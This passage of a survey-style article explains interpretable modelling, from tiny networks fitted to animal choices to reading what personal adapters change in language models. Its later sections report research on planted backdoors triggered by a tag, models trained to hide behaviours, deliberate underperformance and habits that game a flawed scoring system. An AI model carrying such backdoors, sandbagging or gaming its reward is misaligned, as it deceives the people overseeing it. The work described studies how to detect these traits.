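An animal with no preference (L = 0) that chooses left and gets a reward moves to L = 0.4, so its chance of choosing left again rises from 50 to about 60 per cent. If it had preferred right, with L = −1, the same reward would have raised L by 0.6. The line crosses zero at L = 2, a fixed point where further rewards for choosing left leave L unchanged. Because the line slopes gently downwards there, repeated rewards for choosing left move L towards 2 from either side. The steepness of the line is the learning rate.

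The portraits of the classical models are visibly different. In a simple reinforcement-learning model, unrewarded choices move the preference towards indifference, and a reward for a disfavoured option changes the preference a lot. In a one-quantity Bayesian model, an unrewarded choice on the left has the same effect as a rewarded choice on the right, so those two curves coincide. A surprising reward also has little effect in this model when the preference is extreme, because the animal is already confident about which option is better.

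The one-unit network fitted to one monkey looked mostly like reinforcement learning. Unrewarded choices moved the monkey towards indifference, and failure on one side did not count as success on the other. However, the network had two features that none of the classical models had. Some of its curves were bent, meaning that the learning rate depended on the monkey's current preference, and its fixed points were lopsided, indicating a bias towards one option after rewards.

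With two units, the portrait becomes a map of arrows that show how each result moves the two numbers. For a monkey in the same task, Ji-An and colleagues found that the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, when they had expected it to drift towards zero. They then wrote this into a classical model as an explicit rule:

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α₀ × (Q(other) − Q(chosen))

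The new model predicted better than versions in which values decayed to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence that the researchers interpreted the network correctly, because the new model is easy to follow and uses the rule they took from the network.

Several rats and mice also became indifferent between the options after a choice led them to the unusual place and they got a reward there. The effect was stronger in animals that did better at the task (ρ = 0.62), which suggests that it is a real feature of their behaviour.

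### Borrowing data from other subjects

Ji-An and colleagues found that networks fitted to one subject alone needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, depending on the task, to outperform the classical models. With less data, the networks' accuracy fell quickly. Animal experiments often produce enough trials, but experiments on people usually don't.

They solved this by distillation. They first trained a 20-unit teacher network on the choices of all the subjects. The teacher also received each subject's identity and learned a short list of numbers to represent that subject. They then trained a tiny student network for one subject, using only that subject's trials but with the teacher's predictions as the target. A prediction such as a 70 per cent chance of going left carries more information than the single choice recorded on each trial, and it reflects what the teacher has learned from the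 other subjects.

In the hardest animal task, students outperformed the best reinforcement-learning model with 350 trials from one representative mouse, while networks trained on that mouse alone needed 3,000. The 350 excludes the data from the 16 other mice, which the teacher needed. The students also trained on extra copies of the mouse's trials with the options and places relabelled, which made their training set four times as large and may partly explain why they needed fewer trials. Still, the test used trials from this mouse that neither the teacher nor the students had seen, so the students were accurate for this mouse and not just for mice in general.

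Distillation also made it possible to fit networks to people. The three human datasets had between 918 and 1,961 participants, who each completed 150 to 200 trials of tasks with more options or more stages. Student networks with two to four units still beat classical models that tracked as many quantities, but they were no longer as accurate as those with 5 to 20 units, which fitted best.

This weakens the case for readability. People cannot take in a portrait with 20 dimensions, so Ji-An and colleagues used a simpler summary, a linear regression of each change in preference on the current preferences. They applied it to networks with three or four units, which were smaller than the ones that predicted best. The regressions still produced rules that improved the classical models, but some of what the larger networks had learned about these people remained uninterpreted.

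Another way to keep a network readable, besides limiting its number of units, is to penalise it for carrying more information than it needs. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) do this with recurrent networks in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*. Ji-An and colleagues mention such networks as an option for more complex behaviour.

### Several models can fit the same person

A personal model tells you about the person only if other equally accurate models would lead you to the same conclusions. In personalised regression, many models fit the data exactly, and the method relies on its constraints to choose among them. Yao and colleagues note that estimating separate parameters from a single observation is impossible without some such structure. More data per person helps, but does not always remove the problem.

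Even a classical model with four parameters can be hard to estimate accurately. *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation in computational cognitive models* (2024) tested this by simulating behaviour with known parameters and then estimating them. For three of the four, the rank correlation between true and estimated values was between 0.78 and 0.90. For the fourth, a learning rate, it was 0.53, and estimating with a neural network did not improve it. A psychologist who ranked patients by their estimated learning rate would put many of them in the wrong order.

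Ji-An and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that their networks are not arbitrary. Networks trained on different parts of one subject's data made consistent predictions, so the fitted strategy was stable. They also simulated subjects that followed known reinforcement-learning or Bayesian strategies. The networks predicted these choices as well as the true models did, and the number of units in the best network matched the number of quantities the true strategy tracked. As a further check, they trained a classifier to recognise the networks' behaviour and applied it to the animals' actual choices.

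This reply is strong for one-unit networks, whose portraits plot only the preference and its change. Both follow from the predicted probabilities, so two networks with very different weights will have the same portrait if they make the same predictions after every history. The reply is weaker for networks with more units, because these can make the same predictions with different internal states. The simulations also used strategies simple enough that someone had already written them down, so the results don't establish that the method would recover an unfamiliar strategy.

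Larger models can have the same problem. Earlier researchers trained a network with 48 units to earn rewards in a two-stage task, and concluded from its behaviour that it planned ahead using a model of the task. Ji-An and colleagues trained similar networks and found that the networks' portraits looked much more like Bayesian inference. The behavioural patterns in the earlier work were compatible with either strategy.

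### Where the complexity goes

The rule that sets the parameters of simple personal models can also be complex. *The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn, 2023) uses a deep neural network that takes in facts about the context and outputs a linear model with only a few nonzero coefficients. In the paper's experiments, these models could have fewer terms than those from ordinary sparse regression while predicting as well as a standard deep network. A patient could easily see from such a model that blood pressure has a weight of 0.3. But to find out why the weight is 0.3 for her and 0.1 for somebody else, she would have to understand the deep network.

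The assigning rule can be simpler. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) describes a general form in which an encoder turns context into coefficients, and varying-coefficient models are the case with a linear encoder. *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression* (2026) proposes a network with far fewer parameters than a fully connected one, and gives the example of measuring blood oxygen with skin shade as the context. In personalised regression, the rule is a weighted sum of distances, which is also fairly easy to follow.

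But a collection of models with a rule for assigning them is still a single function of the inputs and the context, as in the formula 420 + 20gx. Yao and colleagues prove that, with squared error, linear predictions and fixed features, adapting parameters to context is equivalent to a single flexible regression on inputs and context together. So the collection as a whole need not be simpler than a general model. Its advantage is that someone interested in one person can hold the context fixed and look at the small part that remains.

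Researchers need only the distilled student network to predict what it will do. To tell whether a quirk in it belongs to this person or comes from other people's data, they also need to understand the more complex teacher network, or collect enough trials to fit a network to this person alone. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) favours distillation as a way to turn an opaque model into one that scientists can reason about, but leaves open whether researchers can aim it directly at interpretability instead of accuracy.

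Finally, reading the models takes a long time. At ten minutes each, the networks for the 1,961 people in the largest human dataset would take about 327 hours, or eight working weeks. Ji-An and colleagues instead plotted how the regression coefficients were distributed across participants, which is practical but describes the population rather than each person. Low-rank models are a better way to reduce the work, because a reader can study the shared patterns once and then look only at each person's code. If each code has two numbers, as in the election example, everyone can be plotted on one chart. Lengerich and colleagues used 50 numbers per code for share prices and skin cancer, which is too many to plot this way.

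## Whether smaller neural networks are easier to understand

Most networks described as small are far bigger than the one-unit networks that Ji-An and colleagues could draw. Brenden Lake would rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion, but a million is still too many to draw. They also aren't obviously easier to understand, because each neuron in a smaller network may have to represent more features.

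### Why a small network can be harder to read

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Networks can store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature is then a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron belongs to several patterns, which makes the network harder to read than if each neuron stood for one feature.

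For example, a network can store three features in two neurons by giving them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so a layer that ignores negative values detects only A. If A and B are both present, they score 0.5 each and C scores −1, so the layer still detects the right features, but the signal is weaker. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and every score is 0. The scheme therefore works only when few features occur together. It also makes a single neuron confusing to read, since a value of 0.5 in the first neuron could mean A with B or A with C.

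More neurons reduce the overlap. If m features share d neurons, with m at least d and every direction of length 1, the average squared overlap between two features is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the typical overlap between two features is at least 0.095. The minimum falls to 0.032 with 500 neurons and to zero with 1,000. If 20 other features are active and their overlaps have random signs, the interference with any one feature is about 0.42 with 100 neurons and 0.14 with 500.

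So a smaller network is harder to interpret if it has to represent as many features as a larger one. A network with a narrower task has fewer features to store, so it can be small without much overlap between them. The tiny recurrent networks were interpretable partly because the animals' choices depended on only one to four quantities.

Superposition also affects the connections between features. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, layers communicate through a shared channel called the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has features. Two features that never interact on real data can therefore look strongly connected. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, call these spurious connections interference weights. They point out that interference weights would make a model's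 computations hard to follow even for someone who knew what every feature meant.

### Networks in which most weights are zero

One way to make a network easier to understand is to allow each neuron only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros during the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Ordinary networks, in which almost every weight is nonzero, are called dense.

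Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still reach a loss of 0.15 when every other part of the network was frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They measured a circuit's size by its number of connections.

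The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, meaning that the two models predicted code equally well in general. The circuits suffice for the tasks. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues removed the circuits and left the rest of the network unchanged, and performance on the tasks dropped severely.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to both single and double opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. That value determines whether the model closes the string with a single or double mark.

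Gao and colleagues understood another circuit well enough to predict mistakes the model would make on inputs nobody had tried. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. A long list dilutes the average, so they predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment raised the average and made the model close a simple list with two brackets. However, Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks this closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

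A network can be small in its number of connections or its number of neurons, and their experiments varied these separately. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Spreading a million connections over 100,000 neurons instead of 10,000, for example, gives each neuron an average of ten connections instead of 100. Judged by circuit size, the most readable network has few connections but many neurons.

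Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar capability, because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. One of the team, in a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says that the big advantage of zeroing weights is the certainty that no interference weights remain, but describes the amount of computation needed for training as "terrible". An operator could do this training once for a shared base model, but would have to repeat it for every separate personal network.

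Researchers also dispute whether the small circuits show what the complete model does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues concede part of this. Freezing the rest of the network at its average removes variation that is present in the complete model. A stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other text, was much harder for their circuits to pass. The necessity test shows that a circuit matters, but not that it works in the same way when the rest of the network is running. The bracket predictions are better evidence on that point because they held for the complete model.

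Even if sparse models take too much compute to use, they might help people understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on colons at the ends of lines, had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for circuits in existing dense models, to avoid the compute needed to train sparse ones.

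### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a group of weights does for one task, but each of those weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally processes.

They set the weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For one weight in a sparse code model, the best rule checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

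To score a rule, they compared three versions of the model: one with the weight intact, one with the weight removed everywhere, and one with the weight restored only where the rule applies. Recovery is the share of the damage that this partial restoration repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

The inverse is the same calculation with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse. The rule for the "import" weight had a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0 per cent. A rule that always applies would get the same scores without explaining anything, so a third criterion, coverage, requires that the rule apply to at most half of all positions. A weight passed if recovery was at least 75 per cent and the inverse at most 25 per cent.

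Rules can also fit the text that inspired them by accident. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored each one again on new text, and then on ten separate samples, where it had to pass reliably on average. The percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed were:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
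| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training set. About six times as many weights passed in the sparse model as in the dense one. Without the repeated tests on new text, the dense models would have looked much more interpretable than they are.

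Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most use only the current word or its neighbours, so they can't describe a weight that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation. Some of the unexplained weights may therefore have simple roles that this method cannot express. The absolute percentages are also uncertain. They varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

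These results are about sparsity rather than size. All four models are tiny by current standards, but individual weights in the dense models were still not readable.

### A model trained to use named concepts

The most direct evidence that larger models can be easier to understand comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026). Guide Labs, whose business is interpretable models, published the report, which covers models that have to express their predictions partly in terms of named concepts.

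The company first used an automated system to label its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to styles such as sarcasm. It then inserted a concept module between the last layer of the network and the step that chooses the next word. The module splits the last layer's activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, the score of every possible next word splits exactly into contributions from these three parts. If "goal" has a score of 7, for instance, 4 might come from labelled concepts such as football, 2 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder.

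Madsen and colleagues define four metrics:

- Concept loss is the error in predicting which labelled concepts a passage contains.
- Concept independence loss measures how much the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap.
- Concept contribution is the share of a word's score, in absolute size, that comes from the two concept parts. In the example it is 6/7, or 0.86.
- Known concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5, by a language model, of how well the words that a concept's direction promotes match its label.

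*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) compares models trained over a thousandfold range of computing budgets, using two architectures. All four metrics improved with more computing. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two kinds apart, while more training text mainly improved alignment. The paper suggests that a larger representation has more room for a large vocabulary of concepts. Superposition would predict this, since every model had to fit the same 33,000 concepts, however narrow it was. The smallest models were particularly ill-suited to the task, as the concept module made up about 89 per cent of a model with ten million parameters, compared with 4 per cent of Steerling-8B, the company's largest model, which has eight billion.

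Steerling-8B was scored after its main training, after a second round of training on selected data, and after training to follow instructions.

| Metric | Main training | Second round | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
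| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The independence loss is less predictable than the headline result implies. Guide Labs reports a loss of 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted from its small models using only the total computing budget. The company's more detailed formula, which treats model size and training text separately and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62, so by that standard the result was much worse than expected. Instruction training then almost doubled the loss.

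The metrics also have limits. Nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage, so a model that always predicted "absent" with high confidence could have a low concept loss. Concept contribution includes the unlabelled concepts, which may mean nothing to a person. The module also explains only the last step of the computation. If it attributes "goal" to football, that doesn't show how the earlier layers identified the text as being about football. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

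Guide Labs chose the four metrics, and its training directly rewarded what three of them measure. Nothing in the scaling experiments rewarded the fourth, alignment. An ordinary language model has no concept module, so these metrics are not defined for it. The results show that a model trained for this kind of interpretability can get better at it as it grows, but not that ordinary models become easier to understand with size.

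Steerling-8B is also less capable than most comparable models. Before instruction training it averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8. After instruction training it averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, against 45.4 for five such models. The other models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones would probably widen the gap. But Madsen and colleagues say that the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, which could explain much of the difference. When they trained small models with and without the module, those with it performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with more computing.

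### Steering with a named concept

An operator can use a concept's direction as a steering vector without estimating it first, because the direction is already a parameter of the model.

Steering did not work well at first. Madsen and colleagues tried it on 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept came through and, separately, on the quality of the writing. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality, which gave it a better combined score. For about a third of the concepts, no strength of steering activated the concept at all. The model's training had never included added directions, and it had not learned to respond to them.

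Madsen and colleagues therefore included short phases in the second round of training in which they added concept directions and rewarded the model for expressing those concepts. The concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06, giving a combined score of 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved before the second round. In a smaller experiment that isolated these steering phases, they improved quality more than concept expression and left benchmark results almost unchanged.

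Removing a concept by subtracting its direction makes words that point the opposite way more likely, even if they have nothing to do with the concept. For instance, suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" promoted words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues avoid this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept favours.

### What is known about ordinary models

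A good test of whether size matters would apply one method to ordinary models of several sizes trained on the same data, but there is little evidence of this kind. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues (2026), who found that groups of neurons which recur across models respond more selectively in larger models. Some researchers also have the impression that recent interpretability methods give cleaner results on the largest commercial models than on open models with 27 or 70 billion parameters, though this comparison is not controlled because the models also differ in their training. Still, both observations count against the idea that smaller models are easier to understand.

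Ordinary models may also be easier to understand than researchers assumed, with part of the difficulty coming from the tools used to study them. To get around superposition, many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the model's own neurons can describe its activity just as sparsely, and used those neurons to trace circuits.

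On this evidence, having fewer parameters helps mainly when the network also has less to represent. For a given task, extra neurons seem to make a network easier to understand, provided that each has few connections. Drori's matched pair of models provides the best-controlled evidence for sparsity, but sparsity takes a lot of resources and leaves most individual weights unexplained. Training with named concepts takes fewer resources and labels the last step of a prediction, but only with the concepts included in training.

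The personal adapters described so far have none of these advantages, because they change dense, general-purpose base models that nobody trained to be interpretable.

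## Reading what personal training changed in a shared model

Nobody can fully interpret a large base model, but researchers have found ways to interpret what an adapter changes in it. They can inspect the adapter's weights, compare the model's activations with and without it, or train the model to describe the change in words. An operator with thousands of adapters can also learn by comparing them.

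### One direction in, one direction out

The simplest adapter to inspect is a LoRA adapter of rank one. Its matrix A is a single row a, and B is a single column b, so for an input x the adapter adds

b(a · x)

The number a · x measures how far the input points along a, and the adapter adds b multiplied by that number. If a = (1, 2), b = (3, −1) and x = (2, 1), then a · x = 4 and the adapter adds (12, −4). If x = (2, −1), then a · x = 0 and the adapter adds nothing. To read the adapter, a researcher records a · x over many texts, looks for what the passages where it is highest have in common, and then tests what adding b does to the output.

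This does not work row by row at higher ranks. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point out that for any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so adapters with entirely different rows can make exactly the same change. At rank one, M is a single number and can only rescale a and b. For higher ranks, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity by rewriting each change in a standard form, as a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another. They use this form to predict an adapter's attributes and performance without running the base model. However, nothing guarantees that each piece corresponds to one idea.

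Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one adapter for a model with 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. On three benchmarks, it achieved 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The adapter changes seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so there are 448 pairs of directions to read.

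For each pair, a language model read the 64 passages with the strongest activations, wrote an explanation of up to ten words and judged whether every passage fitted it. Only 22 per cent of the directions had one clear meaning, about the same share as for the base model's own neurons. One direction responded to the word "Wait", and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers. It produced about 2,000 features, more than four times as many, and 62 per cent of them had one clear meaning.

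These percentages describe when a direction is active, not what it does to the output. When Ward and colleagues added the output directions to the model's activations, the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and at that strength the model tended to interrupt itself and backtrack. They also studied only one adapter, and nobody knew in advance what it should contain, so they could not measure how often their readings were correct.

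Watching an adapter's directions move during training has not been reliable either. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* linked a sudden turn in an adapter's vector to a change in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) later found a similar turn at step 200 of training, but the turn did not match the changes in the model's behaviour.

Masiak and colleagues instead change the adapter so that its parts are easier to separate. Their adapters have a higher rank, but typically only 8 of 64 rows are active for each word. This leaves only the order and scale of the rows ambiguous. Each row then works like a steering vector that switches on only for certain inputs.

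Masiak and colleagues tested this by planting a backdoor that made three models repeat a hateful phrase whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. In adapters covering nine layers of one model, the part that produced the backdoor typically took up 7 per cent of the sparse adapter and 69 per cent of an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank. Removing this part of the sparse adapter stopped the backdoor and left the model about as good at following instructions as before, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect on the backdoor. An operator might use this method to find the part of a personal adapter behind a known habit. But the search requires pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, and the researchers did not try to interpret the individual rows.

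### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Researchers can also ignore the weights and look at what training does to the model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At a middle layer, for each of the first five positions in the text, they computed

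δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

The text is unrelated to the training data, so δ captures a shift that is present whatever text the model processes. The researchers turned δ into words in two ways. They inserted it into the model during a simple word-repetition task and looked at which words the model predicted. They also used it as a steering vector. When they amplified δ in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started recommending high-growth stocks.

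The tests covered 33 models with planted behaviours, built on seven base models with between one and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word and one preferred cats. A language-model agent received the words and steered answers, and could also send five prompts to the models before and after training. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation data. For more specific descriptions, the success rates were 30 and 1 per cent, respectively. Another language model graded the answers, but changing the grader made little difference.

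Minder and colleagues also checked that the models were using δ by replacing the part of each activation along δ with its value before training. Three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, while similar replacements along other differences in activations had almost no effect. Two of the three became better at predicting general text, which suggests that δ is partly a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always giving words about cakes a higher probability.

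That also limits what the method can find. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour.

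Training an adapter only on narrow personal data, such as one user's film tags, might leave a clear trace, but the trace could reflect the tagging task rather than the user. Training on broader data, such as someone's emails, recipes and travel plans, might leave little trace. Because δ is an average, it could also miss a preference that depends on context, such as wanting short answers about work and long ones about history.

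### Training a model to describe the change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train one extra adapter to act as a reader. They create thousands of adapters whose effects they know, attach the reader on top of each one, and train only the reader so that the combined model answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" They want the reader to produce correct answers about adapters not used in its training.

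For one test, they made 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which made a model mention a particular topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained a reader on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. For another, they made 8,860 adapters from sets of news stories, each set based on one headline that the stories themselves did not contain. The reader had to produce the headline, again for 100 adapters that it had not seen. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, the average scores were:

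| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Reader trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the model without a reader | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The readers were accurate on the type of adapter they were trained on and almost useless on the other. Asking the models 20 questions without the secret code also worked poorly for finding hidden topics, scoring 1.38. The topic reader still worked when Goel and colleagues replaced the code with an invisible character, so it was not just recognising the code. But when they trained a reader to report the code itself, it got none of the 100 right on any of five base models. A reader might therefore report that a user's adapter makes the model sarcastic without identifying when this happens.

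Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained readers on a wider range of behaviours. They trained their main reader, for a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 600 models covering six families of planted behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models, each trained to hide a worrying behaviour. An agent using the reader made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best method. The lead is modest, though the reader also had to work on models made in quite different ways from those it was trained on.

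The reader often reported behaviours that were not there, usually ones from its own training. One version reported deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of its answers about two models that did this, but also in 16 per cent of its answers about models that did not. Another model had 52 related habits, all of which served to raise its score under a flawed scoring system. The reader found 16 of them but never identified their common purpose. A personal adapter may be more like this model than like a model with a single planted quirk, because a person has many small habits.

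The method worked better on larger models. Within one model family, the share of correct descriptions of similar planted behaviours rose from 38 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77 per cent at 14 billion. The operator must create hundreds of labelled adapters to train the reader, but can then apply it to each new adapter with little effort.

### Whether the description comes from the adapter

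A reader can produce a plausible description of a user without drawing on the adapter. For example, it could call every user polite and fond of concise answers, and be right about many of them. To check for this, a researcher can give the reader another user's adapter and see whether the description gets worse.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, used this control. They studied adapters made from skill documents, which are written instructions for a class of tasks, and tried to recover the instructions from the adapters. Three of their methods gave these results on 37 documents that the readers had not seen:

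| What the reader uses | Instructions recovered, correct adapter | Instructions recovered, wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| A learned summary of all the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Keywords and similar instructions found from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| The same clues, plus running the adapted model | 43.7% | 1.3% |

Comparing the columns reveals a difference between the first two methods, which otherwise look equally good. The reader with the learned summary did just as well with the wrong adapter, so its score came from general patterns in such documents. The weights do hold some information, since another tool could match all 37 adapters to the right documents, but picking a document from a list is much easier than writing down what it contains.

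The third method's success depends on how the adapters were made. These adapters came from a system trained to store the documents' text. Swadha and colleagues also made adapters by training only on answers that followed a document, without showing them its text. Personal adapters are closer to this second kind, because a user's history mostly shows what the user does and rarely describes it. The readers recovered only 1 to 2 per cent of the instructions from the answer-trained adapters, even though those adapters provided about half the benefit of having the document in the prompt. In a smaller experiment, a reader trained on 45 such adapters recovered about 7 per cent.

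They had more success with an agent that ran the model with and without the adapter on the same tasks and wrote instructions based on the differences. In a text game about household chores, these instructions gave the base model 58 per cent of the adapter's improvement. But instructions from an agent given the wrong adapter achieved 48 per cent, since a capable agent can work out sensible household advice for itself. The difference was not statistically significant.

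The adapter mattered more when its behaviour was hard to guess. One adapter wrote configuration files to arbitrary conventions. Instructions based on it produced exactly the right file 21 per cent of the time, while instructions based on a wrong adapter never did. In another test, Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to insert a pointless step into the household game, and the agent identified the step in 10 of 12 attempts. So it should be easier to show that a reading comes from a personal adapter if the user always signs off with an odd phrase than if the user likes clear writing.

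### Treating the collection as data

Comparing many adapters can reveal directions that correspond to differences between people. The best-known example is *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), whose method is called weights2weights. A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. The study fine-tuned one to produce pictures of a particular person, and repeated this for more than 60,000 people.

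Each person's changed weights form one long list of numbers, so each personal model is a point in a space with very many dimensions. The study used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these points vary most, and kept a limited number of those directions. This gives each person a much shorter list of coordinates. Any point in the reduced space can be turned back into a working model, so a new point gives a model of a person who does not exist.

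To find the direction for an attribute such as a beard, the study used labels for the people in the training photographs. It fitted a linear classifier, which gives each model a score

score = v · w + c

where w is the model's position, v is a list of weights and c is a constant. Positive scores mean "beard" and negative ones "no beard". Moving a model along v raises its score. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 0. A model at (0.2, −0.4) has a score of −0.2. Adding 0.5 times v moves it to (0.5, 0), where its score is 0.3, so it should now produce pictures of the same person with a beard.

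The study generated images with the original and edited models and measured whether the attribute had changed while the person remained recognisable, because a change in the classifier's score does not prove that the pictures change as intended. It also used a single photograph to place a new person in the space, and built similar spaces for dog breeds and types of car.

These directions can reflect correlations in the population they come from. If most of the bearded people in the collection were also older, the beard direction might add wrinkles. The method also needs labels. A beard is visible in a photograph, but an operator would have to find out which users like dry humour before fitting a direction for that preference.

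*Adapters as Data* (2026) extends this approach with one neural network that compresses an image adapter's two matrices into a short code and another that turns the code back into an adapter. An operator can edit the code along a fitted direction in the same way. This method can capture patterns that straight directions miss, but it adds two more networks to understand.

Work on language adapters has not got as far. Sui and colleagues found that different users' adapters have much in common, but this overlap does not show what the common directions mean. *Aplaud* (2026) tested whether such directions carry meaning by projecting questions onto them without any information about the user. On one of its datasets, the directions separated questions by topic when the adapter was on, but hardly at all when it was off. This is evidence that the directions represent the subject of a task rather than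 users' traits.

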